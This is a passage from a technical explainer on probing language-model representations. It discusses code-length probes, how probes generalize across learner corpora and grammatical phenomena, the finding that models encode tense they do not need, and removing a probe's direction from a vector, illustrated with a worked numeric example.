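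Code length doesn't remove the effect of repetition, since memorised words shorten the code for any encoder. Filtering measures performance on unfamiliar items, while code length measures how quickly a probe learns from all items, so an experimenter may have good reason to use both. Ray Choudhury and Kalra say that their paper is not a general criticism of code-length probes. Their experiments all used full training sets, the smallest with 1,787 labels. A training set of 50 words would contain far fewer of the test words, so there would be much less to filter out.

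### Language learners and ungrammatical sentences

Recent studies differ on how often probes fail outside their training distribution. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to predict language learners' proficiency from their writing. It reports quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more heavily and equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

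The probes averaged 0.587 on texts from the same collections as the training data and 0.379 on texts from other collections, a fall of about 35%. Their lead over a baseline fell by about 70%, from 0.141 to 0.043. The paper suggests that they may have learned to recognise languages and topics that happened to go with certain proficiency levels. This is plausible because a collection may ask beginners to describe their family and advanced learners to discuss politics.

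Results for grammaticality are more encouraging. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes on one grammatical phenomenon and tested them on that phenomenon and on others. Leaving out the tests on the same phenomenon lowered the proportion of successful probes by an average of only 4.06% at the critical point in the sentence and 2.20% at the end. If each probe had learned a cue specific to its phenomenon, most of the successes should have disappeared.

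Accuracy was still higher when probes were trained and tested on the same phenomenon, by an average of 14.0% at the critical point and 6.64% at the end. This advantage was greatest in small and medium-sized models. The probes therefore seem to combine a general signal with cues that work only for one phenomenon. Training on one phenomenon and testing on another can separate the two, which a single score on familiar data can't do.

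### Properties that a model encodes without needing them

Even if a probe has learned the right rule, the language model may not use the property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

1. They selected training pairs in which both sentences had a main verb in the past tense. This left 69,652 of 392,702 pairs. Tense was now the same everywhere, so it couldn't help a model choose an answer.
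2. They trained one network on these pairs and another on an equally large sample with mixed tenses.
3. They kept both networks fixed and trained probes to predict tense from their sentence vectors. The words that carried the tense in the test sentences did not occur in that role in the probe's training data, so memorising them couldn't help.

They did the same for singular and plural subjects and objects. The next table gives probe accuracy for a network that averages an LSTM's vectors. Chance accuracy is 50%.

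| Property | Property varied in training (%) | Property held constant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The networks encoded tense equally well whether or not it could have been useful. Much of the information about tense came from the pre-trained word vectors they started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, still above chance and still nearly the same for both kinds of training.

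The selection was imperfect because the rule for identifying tense agreed with the probing dataset's own labels 89% of the time, so some variation in tense may have remained. An artificial task without this weakness supports the same conclusion. The network had to decide whether two strings of letters begin with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. Probes could detect the "c" well above chance, even though it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks retained less of this information.

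These experiments used small networks that predate current language models, and they didn't vary the number of probe labels. They still show that a probe can find a property the model doesn't need. Even a probe that succeeds with few labels doesn't show that the model needs the property, because pre-trained word vectors can make it easy to learn before the network has trained on its task.

### Changing the vectors

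Ravichander and colleagues recommend intervening on the representations as a next step. The simplest intervention takes a probe's direction *w* and removes that component from a vector *h*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*w*·*h* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

The experimenter then runs the remaining layers on *h*′ and compares the output with the original. If the output changes, something along that direction affected it.

An unchanged output is harder to interpret. Suppose the model stores a property in two separate components, and the probe's direction covers only the first. Removing that direction leaves the second copy intact, so the output may not change. The experimenter can check for this by training a new probe on the altered vectors. If the new probe succeeds, the vectors still encode the property.

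*Refit the Probe* makes this the central objection to experiments that remove one direction and conclude that the model doesn't need the property. After the researchers erased the whole subspace that carried the property, no linear probe they could fit recovered it. By that stricter test, their models did depend on the representations that the probes had found. This result counters the older experiments' suggestion that models mostly don't use what probes find, but only for the models and tasks in that paper. Removing a larger subspace also risks removing other information, so the experimenter should compare the damage with the damage from erasing an unrelated subspace of the same size.

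A mistake in the probe also affects any intervention that uses it. The truth probe from the 20 sentences has the direction (3, 1), which is mostly length. Removing this direction from a long true sentence changes its vector from (−3, 1) to (−0.6, 1.8). The length component shrinks from −3 to −0.6, while the truth component grows from 1 to 1.8. If the model's output then changed, the experimenter might report that the model relies on truth, even though the intervention had mainly removed length. To avoid this, the experimenter has to find the direction from sentences in which truth and length vary independently.
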